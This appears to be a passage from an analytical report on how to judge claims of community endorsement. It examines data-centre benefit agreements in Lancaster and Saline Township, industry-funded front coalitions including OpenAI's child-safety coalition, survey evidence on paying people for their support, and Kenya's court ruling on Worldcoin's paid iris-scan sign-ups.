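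Other clauses are too vague to test. The owners must "reasonably maximize" their use of rainwater and make the buildings resilient to climate change "where feasible". They must set percentage goals for local hiring but need only make "good faith efforts" to hire locally. The noise clause forbids each campus from exceeding the existing background noise at nearby homes and parks, but sets no fixed decibel limit. Columbia Law School points out that each campus might comply even if the two together made the area louder. After a complaint, the city can demand a new noise test only once every two years.

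A committee of six decides by majority how to spend the foundation's money:

- the city's director of planning and economic development;
- one representative from each of the two companies that own the East campus;
- a board member or officer of the local economic development company, EDC;
- a board member or representative of the foundation;
- one person whom the mayor appoints with the council's consent.

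None of these seats is reserved for a resident, although the mayor could appoint one. The developer's two representatives and EDC's together hold half the votes, so they can block any proposal. The two companies can also audit how the foundation and the city spend the contributions, but the contract doesn't give residents that right. A model agreement from the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, would instead require independent annual audits and a public dashboard.

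### What Lancaster's council voted on

The council approved the agreement on 20 November 2025, although residents had urged it to delay or reject the deal, according to LancasterOnline's *Lancaster City Council votes to approve data center benefits agreement* (2025). Lancaster Stands Up, a community group, told Columbia Law School that the group had received a version of the text only two days before the vote.

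Some of the terms had been public for longer. In August, WITF's *Lancaster city data centers face zoning hearing, possible new regulations* (2025) reported that a city official had described a planned clause on cooling water. But two days is a short time to study a 24-page contract, and residents could not have read some of the most important details. The draft gives the owners of the East campus 60 days after signing to submit their plans for noise, waste heat, emergencies, electronic waste and local hiring. For the West campus, the 60 days start only when the owner finds a suitable tenant.

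The council also was not deciding whether Lancaster should have data centres. In February 2025 the city's zoning officer advised that they were a permitted use of the land, and the owners then bought the sites and started demolition. A resident appealed against the zoning decision, so the question was not fully settled. But by November, rejecting the agreement would probably have meant data centres without the $20 million or the water limit. Frank Arcoleo of Lancaster Stands Up described the deal as essentially an effort to limit potential harm, according to Keystone Newsroom's *Lancaster residents oppose plans for new AI data centers* (2025). A councillor could have voted for it for that reason while wishing the developer had gone elsewhere.

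In the draft, the parties acknowledge that the city has "identified certain concerns" about the project, and present the owners' promises as a response. They also agree that the contract is unrelated to past or future permits. That term may be a precaution against the legal problem Metzger described, but it also makes the contract hard to cite as approval of the project.

The city made a valuable concession by agreeing that new zoning rules for data centres would not apply to the two sites, provided that the owner of the West campus submitted its plans within two years. In July 2026 the council limited future data centres to 16 parcels and required public hearings, noise tests and air-quality tests. It exempted the two sites covered by the CBA, according to a meeting summary by Govly (2026). Residents therefore lost the protection of stricter rules that the council now thought necessary for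 other data centres.

The day before the vote, four local organisations wrote to the council in favour of the agreement, in a letter published by Lancaster Chamber (2025): the chamber of commerce, the Lancaster City Alliance, EDC and the Spanish American Civic Association. They said they had listened to the community and talked to the developer over several weeks. The letter is good evidence of what their leaders thought, but it doesn't mention a survey or a vote of members. EDC also had an interest in the outcome, since the agreement gave it a seat on the spending committee and, according to the city, a formal role in administering the money.

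### Saline Township: from a "no" vote to a settlement

In 2025 the developer Related Digital asked Saline Township, a farming community in Michigan, to rezone 575 acres of farmland for a data centre. The data centre became part of Stargate, the programme of OpenAI and the software company Oracle to build computing capacity for AI. Goldman (2026) reports in *A Michigan farm town voted down plans* that the planning commission rejected the request in September, and that the township's elected board then rejected it by four votes to one.

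Two days after the board's vote, Related Digital and the landowners sued. They argued that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land because it had no industrial zone. Within weeks the township signed a court-approved settlement that let the project proceed. Construction began in November.

The township received about $14 million in benefits, more than ten times its annual budget of roughly $1 million. The benefits included about $4 million to preserve farmland, as well as money for fire departments and local projects. The developer also accepted limits on noise, water use and further expansion.

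Officials said they settled mainly because of legal and financial risks, rather than because they liked the project. "We didn't invite them, we didn't encourage them," said the township's attorney, Fred Lucas. The township's lawyers had advised that the developer might be able to build anyway, for example by working with the University of Michigan, which does not have to follow local zoning in the same way. The township's insurer would pay only part of the legal costs, and a defeat could have left homeowners with large bills.

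Even the board's one vote in favour was not an endorsement. Kelly Marion, the township clerk, said she voted yes because she thought the township could not win against the developer, not because she favoured a data centre.

### Why a settlement is not an endorsement

Simple arithmetic shows how someone can reasonably settle with a developer whose project they oppose. Let V be the value to the township of keeping the data centre out, p its chance of winning in court, C its legal costs, and B the benefits it gets by settling. If losing means getting the data centre with no benefits, then fighting is worth p × V − C on average, and settling is worth B. The township does better by settling when:

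B > p × V − C

To prefer the data centre with its benefits to no data centre at all, the township would need:

B > V

Suppose that keeping the data centre out is worth $100 million to residents, that they have a 10% chance of winning in court and that a case costs $2 million. Fighting is then worth $8 million on average (0.10 × 100 − 2), so a $14 million settlement is better. But residents would still have to be paid more than $100 million before they preferred having the data centre. An outsider therefore cannot work out what people think of a project from the fact that they settled. Apart from the $14 million, these figures are invented, and nobody has measured what keeping the data centre out is worth to residents of Saline Township.

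The same reasoning applies without a lawsuit. If a council believes it cannot stop a project, p is close to zero and almost any benefit is worth accepting. Lancaster's council was probably near that position.

The settlement also bypassed a possible public vote. In Michigan, residents can seek a referendum when a township rezones land, but the settlement allowed the data centre without formally changing the zoning. Kathryn Haushalter, who lives across the road from the site, tried to join the lawsuit to challenge the settlement. In February 2026 a judge refused her request, partly because she had applied late and the deal would be hard to undo.

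Goldman says almost all residents oppose the project, while Related Digital says some neighbours and local organisations support it. Neither side has a survey. The board's four-to-one vote before the lawsuit is the clearest evidence of its own view.

A later gift adds little evidence that residents endorsed the project. OpenAI, Oracle and other companies gave $10 million towards a recreation centre in the city of Saline, a separate municipality from the township. According to Hoplamazian, city mayor Brian Marl met the companies once it was clear that the data centre would be built, and they offered the money just before the groundbreaking. Marl saw the gift as an attempt to win favour and didn't think it had changed many people's feelings about the project.

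### Looking for the contracts

Few of these agreements are easy to find, so few outsiders can examine them. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research organisation in Washington, searched for them in 2026 and by 11 August had found eight between data-centre developers and local governments. FAS's *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* (2026) reports that only Lancaster's was a fully executed and publicly posted CBA. Most of the others had different names, such as "development agreement", and FAS had to obtain some through public-records requests.

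The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* (2026) later compared ten agreements, all made by city or county governments and none with a residents' group. Such groups may still sign contracts with data-centre developers. Public-records requests reach only documents that public bodies hold, so the search would have missed a private contract between a developer and a neighbourhood association. The report calls all ten agreements "executed", but notes that some of St. Louis's terms may still have been under negotiation.

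Before there is a contract, developers often ask officials to sign non-disclosure agreements that stop the officials from discussing a project during negotiations. World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress* reports that 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with data centres have signed them, and that residents may get only a few weeks' notice before officials approve a project. Secrecy can continue after the contract is signed. The agreement in DeKalb, Illinois, treats building plans as confidential and gives the developer time to redact documents before the city answers a records request.

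A dated non-disclosure agreement is useful evidence because it shows when officials knew about a project that they could not discuss with residents. Residents cannot give informed approval to a project they do not know about, and an official who has promised silence cannot ask them what they think. Officials may still have good reasons for some confidentiality, such as keeping land prices from rising before a company buys.

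The full contracts also show what communities give in return for their benefits. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, will receive $18 million for a community fund but will give the developer tax rebates that FAS estimates at $529 million over 20 years. The city may still gain overall, because it might have received no tax from the site without the project. But an announcement that mentioned only the $18 million would leave out the much larger rebates. Lancaster's agreement contains no tax breaks.

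Residents of Frederick County, Maryland, sought a referendum in November 2026 on the zone set aside for data centres. Maryland's highest court blocked it, ruling that zoning decisions were not subject to referendum and that the question was unclear in any case. The county then signed an agreement with the developer, which promised more than $110 million, and agreed to freeze its zoning rules during construction. The contract is evidence of what county officials accepted, but how residents would have voted is unknown.

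The Associated Press article *Facing pushback on data centers, tech giants are promising hosts more money* reported in October 2026 that companies had begun to respond to the criticism by promising host communities less secrecy, fewer requests for public subsidies or more money. Less secrecy would make endorsement claims easier to check, but more money would make a community's agreement harder to interpret, because it gives the community more reason to sign even if it dislikes the project.

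### What payment for support measures

In June 2026, the National Security Institute at the University of Virginia surveyed more than 3,200 American adults about data centres for its *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026). It found that 65% opposed one in their local area and fewer than one in five supported it. The researchers then asked the 2,642 people who did not support one to imagine that a technology company was negotiating a one-time tax rebate for all local residents, and asked how large the rebate would have to be before they were willing to say that they supported the data centre.

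The median answer was $10,000, but 22% would need more than $1 million. The median rose with income, reaching $25,000 for people in households earning $75,000 to $150,000 a year and $50,000 for those earning more.

A median of $10,000 means that a rebate of that size would satisfy about half of the non-supporters. They were roughly 82% of the sample, so adding half of them (about 41%) to the 18% or so who already supported a data centre brings support to nearly 60%. If a town resembled the national sample and people behaved as they said they would, a developer could pay each resident $10,000 and then truthfully report that most of them said they supported the project, though fewer than one in five had done so before.

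Whether that majority would show real support depends on why people changed their answers. Some residents may sincerely think that a data centre with a large rebate is a good deal for the town, and compensation can be a legitimate part of what people approve. Others may dislike the data centre as much as before but be willing to say otherwise for money. The survey results don't distinguish these groups, because respondents were asked when they would be "willing to say" that they supported construction. The offer was also hypothetical, and people may behave differently when real money and a real building are involved.

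NorthPoint Development has already made a similar offer, proposing to pay $10,000 to every household in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, if it could build a data centre for Amazon there. Hoplamazian reports that some residents called this a bribe. Because the payment depends on permission to build, it gives residents a reason to favour approval whatever they think of the project. Paying individuals also raises questions about consent, as Worldcoin's paid sign-ups in Kenya did, but in Hazle Township neighbours who refused the money would still have to live beside the data centre.

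A volunteer fire department in Osage County, Oklahoma, turned down $250,000 from Google, more than its annual budget, because of local concerns about a planned data centre. A refusal like this is more informative than an acceptance, because the fire department had a strong financial reason to say yes.

### Can an elected council speak for residents?

The best argument for treating a council's signature as the community's is that residents chose the council to make such decisions. Like the union negotiators at Kaiser Permanente, councillors can bargain over details that thousands of people could not settle by ballot. They usually vote in public, and voters can remove them. A community group that signs a community benefits agreement may have no comparable mandate, as the dispute over Atlantic Yards showed.

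As with union leaders, though, a mandate to decide doesn't show that voters agree with each decision. Councils and voters can disagree widely here, because councils are elected every few years while opinion on data centres is changing within months. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reported that 61% of American adults opposed new data centres in their area, 12 percentage points more than in February and March 2026. Many councillors won their seats before anyone asked them about the subject. In Festus, Missouri, half the council lost re-election after approving a data centre, according to an advocacy group's post, Bull Moose Project's *A Way Forward on Data Centers*. Voters there could punish the decision only after it was made, and the contract runs for years.

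The opposing argument, that a CBA shows only the terms on which the community side stopped resisting, fits Saline Township well but doesn't hold as a general rule. A council that is free to refuse may sign because it thinks the whole package, including the data centre, is good for the town. The contract looks the same in both cases, so a checker needs to know what the council could have done instead of signing, and whether it voted on the project or only on the terms.

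In Lancaster, the council's vote shows that elected representatives accepted protections and payments for data centres that already had zoning clearance. In Saline Township, the record shows only that officials settled a lawsuit. If a company told investors or another town that either community had endorsed its project, it would be claiming more than the contract shows.

Direct votes are possible in some places and can give a clear answer. In June 2026, 86% of those voting in Monterey Park, California, approved a ban on data centres. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66% backed a rule that developers must win a public vote before receiving tax incentives, though that vote covers only the incentives. A developer that wanted to claim a town's endorsement could go further by publishing the full contract, asking the council to put the project itself to a vote where state law allows, and promising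 not to sue if it lost.

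## Coalitions with undisclosed funders: OpenAI's child-safety campaign and the data-centre groups

Unlike a community benefits agreement, which names the parties that signed it, a campaign coalition can publish a list of supporters without naming the company that recruited them and paid for the campaign. Critics call an organisation a front group if it presents itself as independent or local but does not disclose who funds or runs it, and they call the imitation of grassroots support "astroturfing". In 2026 reporters traced one such coalition to OpenAI and several others to the data-centre industry's trade association.

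OpenAI's campaign sought endorsements for legislation rather than a product rollout, so it falls outside the strict definition of an endorsement claim, but it raises the same evidence problem. The company wanted to show that people who care about children supported its proposal, and lawmakers needed to know who those people were, whom they spoke for and what the organisers had told them.

### The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition

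In 2025 OpenAI's lobbyists opposed a California bill, co-sponsored by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, on children's use of chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October. Common Sense then proposed a ballot measure, and OpenAI proposed a competing one. On 9 January 2026 the two announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which would require chatbot companies to check users' ages, protect minors from harmful content and undergo independent audits. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported that the joint measure would remove the right to sue that Common Sense's original version gave individuals, and would leave enforcement to the state's attorney general.

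Common Sense Media (2026) described itself as the author of the Act and welcomed OpenAI's "full support". Its founder, James Steyer, said the group's polling showed that overwhelming numbers of California voters wanted stronger protections, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*. That is evidence that voters supported stronger protections in general, but it doesn't show that they preferred this measure to one that let families sue. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told KQED that the partnership appealed to the company because Common Sense had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents. He said such trust mattered for "the societal license to be able to operate", which is close to the mining industry's phrase "social licence to operate".

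The San Francisco Standard reported on 1 April that OpenAI was the sole funder of the coalition promoting the Act, and that some of the groups supporting it had not known this. *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit From* (Zukas, 2026) gives the most detailed summary of the Standard's findings. Zukas writes for a company that sells VPN software, which people can use to get around age checks, so the article's hostile tone is unsurprising. Other outlets agree on the main points, but they also rely on the Standard, so they do not independently confirm its reporting.

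According to Zukas, three OpenAI lawyers formed the coalition on 8 January as a political action committee (PAC), an organisation that raises and spends money for campaigns. OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote the Act. In February the organisers emailed child-safety groups about an initiative "sponsored by Common Sense". The description was accurate but omitted OpenAI, whose name appeared only in the small print of an attached flyer.

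The backers then put the ballot measure on hold and turned to the state legislature. In March the organisers asked groups to endorse "core policy principles for AI child safety", this time without mentioning OpenAI even in small print. The coalition's homepage and membership page did not mention it either. The same month, EPIC (2026), a privacy-rights organisation, joined other groups in asking OpenAI to withdraw the ballot measure. They objected that it limited families' ability to sue and let a company write the rules for its own conduct.

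The coalition launched on 17 March with 14 listed organisations. Two resigned after learning of OpenAI's role, and a third learned of it only when the Standard called. Zukas does not name these organisations. Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work* that Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, had declined to join after discovering the connection. The organisers had also named the offices of state Assembly members as collaborators, but those members told the Standard they had not discussed any bill with the coalition.

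At least three of the 14 organisations therefore appear to have lent their names without knowing who was paying. Some of the others may have known and joined anyway. An organisation could reasonably endorse principles on child safety whoever wrote them, but the organisers were also asking to use its name in a company's lobbying campaign, which is a separate decision. For the two groups that resigned, that decision depended on who the funder was.

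OpenAI had not hidden its support for the Act itself. A local television report described the company as "joining forces" with the coalition, according to a summary on the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*. That phrase suggests the coalition already existed, but OpenAI's lawyers had created it.

OpenAI did not respond to Gizmodo's questions about its involvement for *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. Two months later, in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI wrote that advocacy groups should "be honest about whom they represent" and avoid astroturfing, but it did not mention the coalition. It also said that many technology companies had started employee-funded PACs or funded existing ones to shape the public narrative around AI, and that OpenAI had not. This is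 hard to reconcile with the Standard's findings, unless OpenAI did not count a committee founded by its own lawyers as either kind of PAC.

In August the company was more open about its support for a later child-safety bill, SB 1119. OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in its own name, citing its "leadership" on the earlier Act. Because the letter came from OpenAI itself, the governor could see that it was evidence only of what the company wanted.

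### North Carolina Connects and its sister groups

In the summer of 2026, a group called North Carolina Connects ran advertisements praising the economic benefits of data centres. Mitzi Parrott, whose land in Vance County could border one, saw an ad on the evening news and guessed that the industry had paid for it. Inside Climate News' *The Data Center Industry's PR Blitz Is Backfiring* reported that she was right and that the group was backed by the Data Center Coalition, a Virginia trade association whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The coalition did not identify itself in the ads.

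The association told Inside Climate News that North Carolina Connects represents "stakeholders from the data center ecosystem", including the association itself. The group's name encourages viewers of its ads to think they are hearing from North Carolinians, although this description doesn't literally claim that residents support data centres. One ad stressed that data centres pay for every kilowatt hour they use, but left out that until July most had paid no sales tax on that electricity. The exemption was worth up to $2.2 million a year to a large project.

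Reporters traced the wider network through several kinds of record. Jackson and Totoni (2026), in *Big Tech's PR Playbook for Overcoming Data Center Opponents*, found that Virginia Connects spent about $700,000 in the 2024 financial year on mailers, text messages and other outreach. Its tax return listed Josh Levi, the head of the Data Center Coalition, as its principal officer. The Texas Tribune had reported that the coalition also set up Texas Connects. Groups in Indiana, Pennsylvania, Ohio, Georgia and Oregon used similar website templates and the same Google Ads ID, which identifies an advertiser's account.

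The tax return is the best of these clues, because the group files it and has to name its officers in it. Nonprofits file months after the year ends, though, so a return may not be available until after a council has voted. Anyone can look for a shared advertising ID straight away, but one agency might use the same account for unrelated clients. Levi removed most of the doubt by telling Jackson and Totoni that the groups belonged to America Connects, an initiative that began in Virginia in 2024 and was expanding to other states.

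Missourians for Data and Technology Advancement (MODATA) came closer to claiming an endorsement. It called itself a "broad coalition" of businesses, utilities and labour organisations but did not list its members on its website. It published an ad, bought by an out-of-state public-relations firm, that quoted the head of Jefferson County's government. He said he knew nothing about the group. MODATA replied that it tracks and amplifies officials' positive comments. Even if the quotation was accurate, the ad made him look like a supporter of the group's campaign.

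Undisclosed ties can also affect what officials hear at public meetings. In Doña Ana County, New Mexico, OpenAI and Oracle are developing a data centre called Project Jupiter. Daisy Maldonado, a candidate for the county commission, told Jackson and Totoni that a man who introduced himself as a community organiser had recruited people to speak for the project. She later learned that he worked for BorderPlex Digital Assets, one of the companies involved. Others reported that he had spoken at commission meetings without disclosing his employer. BorderPlex did not respond to the reporters. Commissioners who counted him, or anyone who spoke only because he had asked them to, as independent supporters would have overestimated local support.

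### What a list of supporters is worth

Build American AI is part of a pro-industry political network called Leading the Future, whose largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. OpenAI says the Brockmans donate in a personal capacity and that the company does not direct the network. Jackson and Totoni cite a report by the news site Transformer that Build American AI spent more than half a million dollars on social media ads to collect contact details from 500,000 to one million supporters. The ads therefore cost about a dollar or less per supporter.

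The million names on the list would make up only about 0.4% of American adults, even if each belonged to a different adult. By the formula for missing answers, the list is compatible with a large majority against data centres.

Even the 0.4% is a measure of support only if everyone who signed up approved of the same thing. A sign-up form usually has no way to answer "no", and the campaign chooses the wording and who sees the ad. Someone who gives an email address because they want America to stay ahead of China in AI has not approved of a data centre beside their house. People who lose interest or change their minds also tend to stay on the list unless they remove themselves.

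A campaign could make its list more informative by publishing the exact statement people agreed to, the number of confirmed addresses and how many of them are in the affected town. It could also report how many people turned up to a hearing when asked, which would at least separate committed supporters from people who clicked once.

### What independent polls show

The Annenberg survey of 1,320 adults, conducted between mid-June and mid-July 2026, found that 61% opposed new data centres in their area. Random sampling error in a survey of that size is roughly three percentage points, far too small to turn a minority into 61%. The University of Virginia's survey in June found similar opposition, at 65%. Academic researchers ran both surveys and gave respondents the option of saying no.

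These results contradict any suggestion that Americans in general want data centres nearby, but they don't show what people in Vance County think. Inside Climate News reported that across North Carolina, ten counties, 17 cities and the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians had temporarily banned new data centres, while two local governments had rejected a ban. This suggests strong opposition where the issue has come up, but many of the state's local governments may never have considered a ban.

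Opinion can also change once a general idea becomes a specific proposal. Jeremy Solomon runs Learnewable, a company that uses AI to analyse local rules and public comments. He told Inside Climate News that sentiment turns negative as soon as a proposal appears in a county's public record, and that the friendliest counties are those where nobody has proposed anything. People who comment on planning proposals are not a random sample, so his data may exaggerate the change. Still, a developer should not cite a favourable survey taken before its proposal as approval of the project.

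In Henry County, Indiana, Commissioner Steve Dellinger voted for a local data centre and said publicly that most of his constituents supported it. An opposition group obtained his correspondence and found that over 80% of the messages urged him to vote against it, a figure that fellow commissioner Susan Huhn confirmed. The messages do not prove that 80% of residents were opposed, but unless Dellinger had a survey or some other source, the evidence he had was against his claim.

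### Who pays the opponents

Supporters of data centres say their opponents also have hidden backers. In May 2026, people protested in Salt Lake City against a 40,000-acre project backed by the investor and television personality Kevin O'Leary. O'Leary responded that foreign accounts linked to the Chinese Communist Party were behind the backlash, and that a foreign-financed fund of "hundreds of millions of dollars" opposed data centres. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum also blamed "foreign-directed propaganda".

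Neither man produced conclusive evidence, according to *Amid Data Center Protests, a Billionaire and the Trump Administration See a Foreign Plot*, an article by Halper in The Washington Post. O'Leary's firm pointed to a website about the funding of groups involved in the Utah dispute. The tax filings on the site showed only tens of thousands of dollars of foreign-linked money that could have gone towards opposing data centres. The site also listed a $460,000 donation from 2022, but that went to a Senate campaign.

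Several groups aligned with the technology and energy industries or the Trump administration have published reports making a broader case. One of these, Power the Future's *Manufactured Outrage* (2026), argues that national environmental organisations supply the money, lawyers and talking points for supposedly local opposition to data centres. Some of the coordination it describes is real. Food & Water Watch, a national campaign group, coordinated a letter from more than 230 organisations demanding a moratorium, and one of its organisers said a New York moratorium bill was "our idea". In Georgia, the Sierra Club published a toolkit with talking points and sample emails.

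The funding evidence is less convincing. In 2019, years before the present campaign, the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss's foundation gave $9.5 million to the New Venture Fund. The fund later gave $100,000 to the Sierra Club Foundation, and a related fund gave the Sierra Club $3.84 million. Tax records show these grants, but not that the money paid for work on data centres. The Wyss Foundation told Halper that it does not fund opposition to data centres. A grant to a national organisation is also not evidence that anyone paid people to attend a protest. To show that, an accuser would need something like a payment record, a job advert or testimony from someone who took the money.

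Power the Future concedes that the residents at town halls "are real" and that their concerns about water and power bills are legitimate. Sam Lyman, who wrote a similar report for the Bitcoin Policy Institute, told Halper that foreign propaganda was only one factor. Opponents accept that bots and foreign accounts probably join the online argument. That is a good reason to discount anonymous posts, but a weak reason to ignore residents who give their names at a hearing. Opponents of a Google project outside Tulsa, Oklahoma, said they had paid for their lawsuit almost entirely with small donations, some of them raised at a barbecue. Their one large donor was the Oklahoma Farm Bureau, which gave $15,000.

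Opponents should meet the standard they apply to the industry. Food & Water Watch received $8.25 million in 2023 from two foundations that Power the Future says were passing on money from anonymous donors. Food & Water Watch does not name its individual donors. A letter from 230 organisations doesn't show that their members voted on it. But the groups that signed could see which organisation was asking, unlike the recipients of the OpenAI coalition's emails in March. The Piedmont Environmental Council, which Power the Future criticises for running about 60 ads in Virginia, ran them under its own name.

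A council that receives 200 copies of a sample email should check how many came from residents. If all of them did, 200 residents cared enough to send it, even if someone else wrote the text.

OpenAI has itself argued that funders matter. In 2025 it subpoenaed several small advocacy groups that had criticised its plans to become a more conventional for-profit company. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes a company lawyer who said the main goal was transparency about who funded them. The groups denied ties to Elon Musk or Meta. One of OpenAI's clues was that a group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The Decoder reported that the elderly owners had named the company after the street, which used to be Tesla Street. A similar name alone doesn't prove a funding link, though it is a reason to look for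 a tax return or a payment.

### What US disclosure rules cover

The main federal standard for paid endorsements comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law. Its Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, call for clear disclosure of any connection between an endorser and a seller that the audience would not expect and that could affect the endorsement's credibility, which can include payment, employment and free products. An organisation's endorsement must also come from a process that fairly reflects its collective judgement, so a director's private opinion isn't enough. The guides are not binding, and to act against an advertiser, the FTC must show that the advertiser broke the general law against deceptive commercial practices.

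A separate FTC rule on fake reviews, from 2024, does carry penalties. Among other things, it forbids a business from presenting an organisation it controls as a source of independent opinions about its products.

The FTC's rules would apply if OpenAI secretly paid parents to praise ChatGPT. They probably do not cover its coalition, which asked groups to support legislation, because the FTC regulates commerce and the US Constitution protects political advocacy more strongly than advertising. It is less clear whether the rules cover the data-centre ads. The FTC's guides apply to promoting an industry as well as a product, but North Carolina Connects was not selling anything to viewers, and the ads were about a public controversy. The same doubt applies to the social media influencers whom Build American AI recruited to promote data centres.

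Election law covers some cases that consumer law does not. For any ballot-measure committee that has raised more than $1 million, California's campaign-finance regulator, the FPPC, publishes the ten largest contributors among those who gave over $10,000 (*November 2026 Pending & Circulating Ballot*). Zukas describes the small print on the coalition's February flyer as legally required. The small print disappeared once the organisers were seeking support for general principles instead of a ballot measure, which suggests they no longer thought the requirement applied.

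Federal broadcasting rules require television and radio stations to identify who paid for an ad. If the ad concerns a controversial public issue, the station must also keep a list of the sponsor's directors or senior officers for the public to inspect. Parrott could therefore ask her local station for its file on North Carolina Connects. Two other Vance County residents saw the same ad on a streaming service and on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, where these rules do not apply.

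State lobbying law may offer another route to disclosure. In New Mexico, the group Elevate New Mexico promoted Project Jupiter with mailers showing a smiling young woman under the words "A new day for New Mexico". Reporters from Source New Mexico found that she was a stock-photo model and that the group's mailing address was in Virginia. In April 2026, seven months after Doña Ana County approved the project's bonds, the State Ethics Commission sued to make the group register as a lobbyist.

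## Worldcoin in Kenya: whether paid sign-ups are consent

In July 2023 the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin began a campaign in Kenya that openly offered people tokens worth about $50 if they let it scan their eyes. Hundreds of thousands accepted, and the company attributed the queues to sign up to "overwhelming" demand for its service. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that the participants' consent had not been free, specific or informed.

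### What the project collects

Worldcoin is a project of Tools for Humanity, which has companies in San Francisco and Berlin. Its founders include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Alex Blania, the chief executive of Tools for Humanity. The project's scanner, a metal ball called the Orb, photographs a person's irises and face. According to TechMoran's *Kenya Confirms Deletion of Worldcoin Biometric Data* (2026), the Orb turns the iris image into a unique numeric code. The project compares each new code with earlier ones to tell whether someone has registered before. A person who passes receives a World ID, a digital proof that they are human and have signed up only once.

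Worldcoin's makers say that as AI gets better at passing for people, websites need a way to tell the two apart. The company promises a "reliable solution for distinguishing humans from AI online" (quoted in Mureithi, 2024, *Five Things to Learn from Kenya's Inquiry into Worldcoin's Activities*). Fortune (2023) reported that the project also claimed its token might point the way to a basic income funded by AI.

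The company's consent form also asked people to let it train AI models on their iris images. Someone might want a World ID without wanting to supply training data, so approval of one does not imply approval of the other.

### The launch and its numbers

Worldcoin launched publicly on 24 July 2023. On 1 August a company consultant said that 350,000 Kenyans had had their eyes scanned (Kirui, 2023, *Over 350,000 Kenyans sign up for Worldcoin one week after launch*). Each person received 25 tokens, which different sources valued at $45 to $60 in total. Police closed the main site in Nairobi that afternoon because of the crowds, and the interior ministry suspended the project the next day.

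*Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (JURIST, 2023) reports that the company described demand for its "proof of personhood verification services" as overwhelming and said tens of thousands of people had queued over three days. In September, its head of government relations told Parliament about "endless comments from Kenyans who want to know when we are coming back". In both statements, the company treated the turnout as a sign that Kenyans wanted the service.

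The figure of 350,000 is doubtful. In September the company told Parliament that 635,000 Kenyans had downloaded its app but 345,000 of them had not yet been scanned, according to Citizen Digital's *Worldcoin says 635K Kenyans have downloaded crypto app*. That leaves about 290,000 people scanned, 60,000 fewer than the consultant claimed. Some of them may have signed up before launch week, because the project had been collecting data in Kenya since 2021. allAfrica reported that an official told MPs the 350,000 made up 25% of Worldcoin's customers, which implies 1.4 million customers worldwide, but the project had signed up about 2 million people before the launch, according to The Conversation.

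People in the queues often gave money as their reason for coming. In Nation's *Kenyans scanning their eyeballs for Sh7,000 Worldcoin cryptocurrency tokens*, one man said he had arrived by 5 a.m. because of talk on social media about "free money". Virginia Ng'ang'a, a graduate looking for work, said that with such an offer "you have nothing to lose". A student told MPs that he had been sceptical until he heard about the token, according to The Standard's *"I was skeptical at first," students narrate Worldcoin registration experience*. These accounts show that the company could not assume that everyone in the queue wanted a World ID. Reporters and MPs chose whom to hear, so the accounts can't be used to estimate how many people came for the money.

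### Who sued, and over what

Five organisations went to court in August 2023: the Katiba Institute, the Law Society of Kenya, the Kenya Human Rights Commission, the International Commission of Jurists and the African Center for Open Governance. According to the judgment, Kenya Law's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), they sued the two Tools for Humanity companies, two offshore companies behind the token, and a Kenyan agent called Platinum De Plus. They also named several public bodies, including Kenya's data regulator, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC), which supported most of their case.

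Tools for Humanity objected that the five organisations had no right to sue and had not shown that the company took any of their members' data. Justice Roselyne Aburili let the organisations sue in the public interest. The affidavits she describes came from the organisations, companies and regulators, not from people who had queued to sign up. Neither side had surveyed those people, although the company had inferred from the queues that Kenyans approved, and its opponents inferred that it had exploited the people in them.

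### The impact assessment

Kenyan law requires an organisation to conduct a data protection impact assessment, a study of the risks to people and how to reduce them, before it handles data in a way likely to put them at high risk. Aburili held that the companies had not conducted one. Tools for Humanity said it had submitted an assessment in June 2022 and updated it in September 2023. The regulator acknowledged receiving a document but argued that it had never found the assessment adequate. Aburili did not explain what was wrong with the assessment, and her order covers both a missing assessment and an inadequate one.

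Aburili also held that the companies had repeatedly ignored the regulator, the ODPC. Her main example was an email of 14 September 2022 in which lawyers for Tools for Humanity said it would proceed, which she called "utter defiance". This example is weaker than it looks, because the ODPC had told the company in June to restrict its use of Kenyans' data for 60 days or until it gave a clear lawful basis, and the email came 83 days later. The ODPC also sent mixed signals by registering the Berlin company the day after the email and the American one in April 2023. It was much clearer on 30 May 2023, when it ordered both companies to stop collecting sensitive data immediately. Worldcoin launched publicly eight weeks later.

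### The findings on consent

Kenya's Data Protection Act defines consent as an "express, unequivocal, free, specific and informed" sign of a person's wishes. Aburili found three main defects.

First, the tokens could be an "irresistible incentive", especially for vulnerable people who knew little about their privacy rights, so those who accepted had not consented freely. She called the offer a way of "luring desperate and poor Kenyans".

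Second, people had not received enough information. The disclosures were vague, and agents often installed the app and accepted the terms on users' behalf. Aburili found no evidence that the company had adequately dealt with long-term risks such as misuse of the data.

Third, the company used one consent for many purposes. According to the regulator, the form covered checking whether a person was unique, improving algorithms, training AI models, training staff and sending data to several countries. People could not accept some of these uses and refuse others.

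Other findings concerned the companies' compliance with procedures, which is separate from what people agreed to.

| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| The companies began collecting data before they had registered properly. | Procedure |
| They had no adequate impact assessment. | Procedure |
| They continued despite the regulator's orders. | Procedure |
| They used the Orb without approval from the communications regulator. | Procedure |
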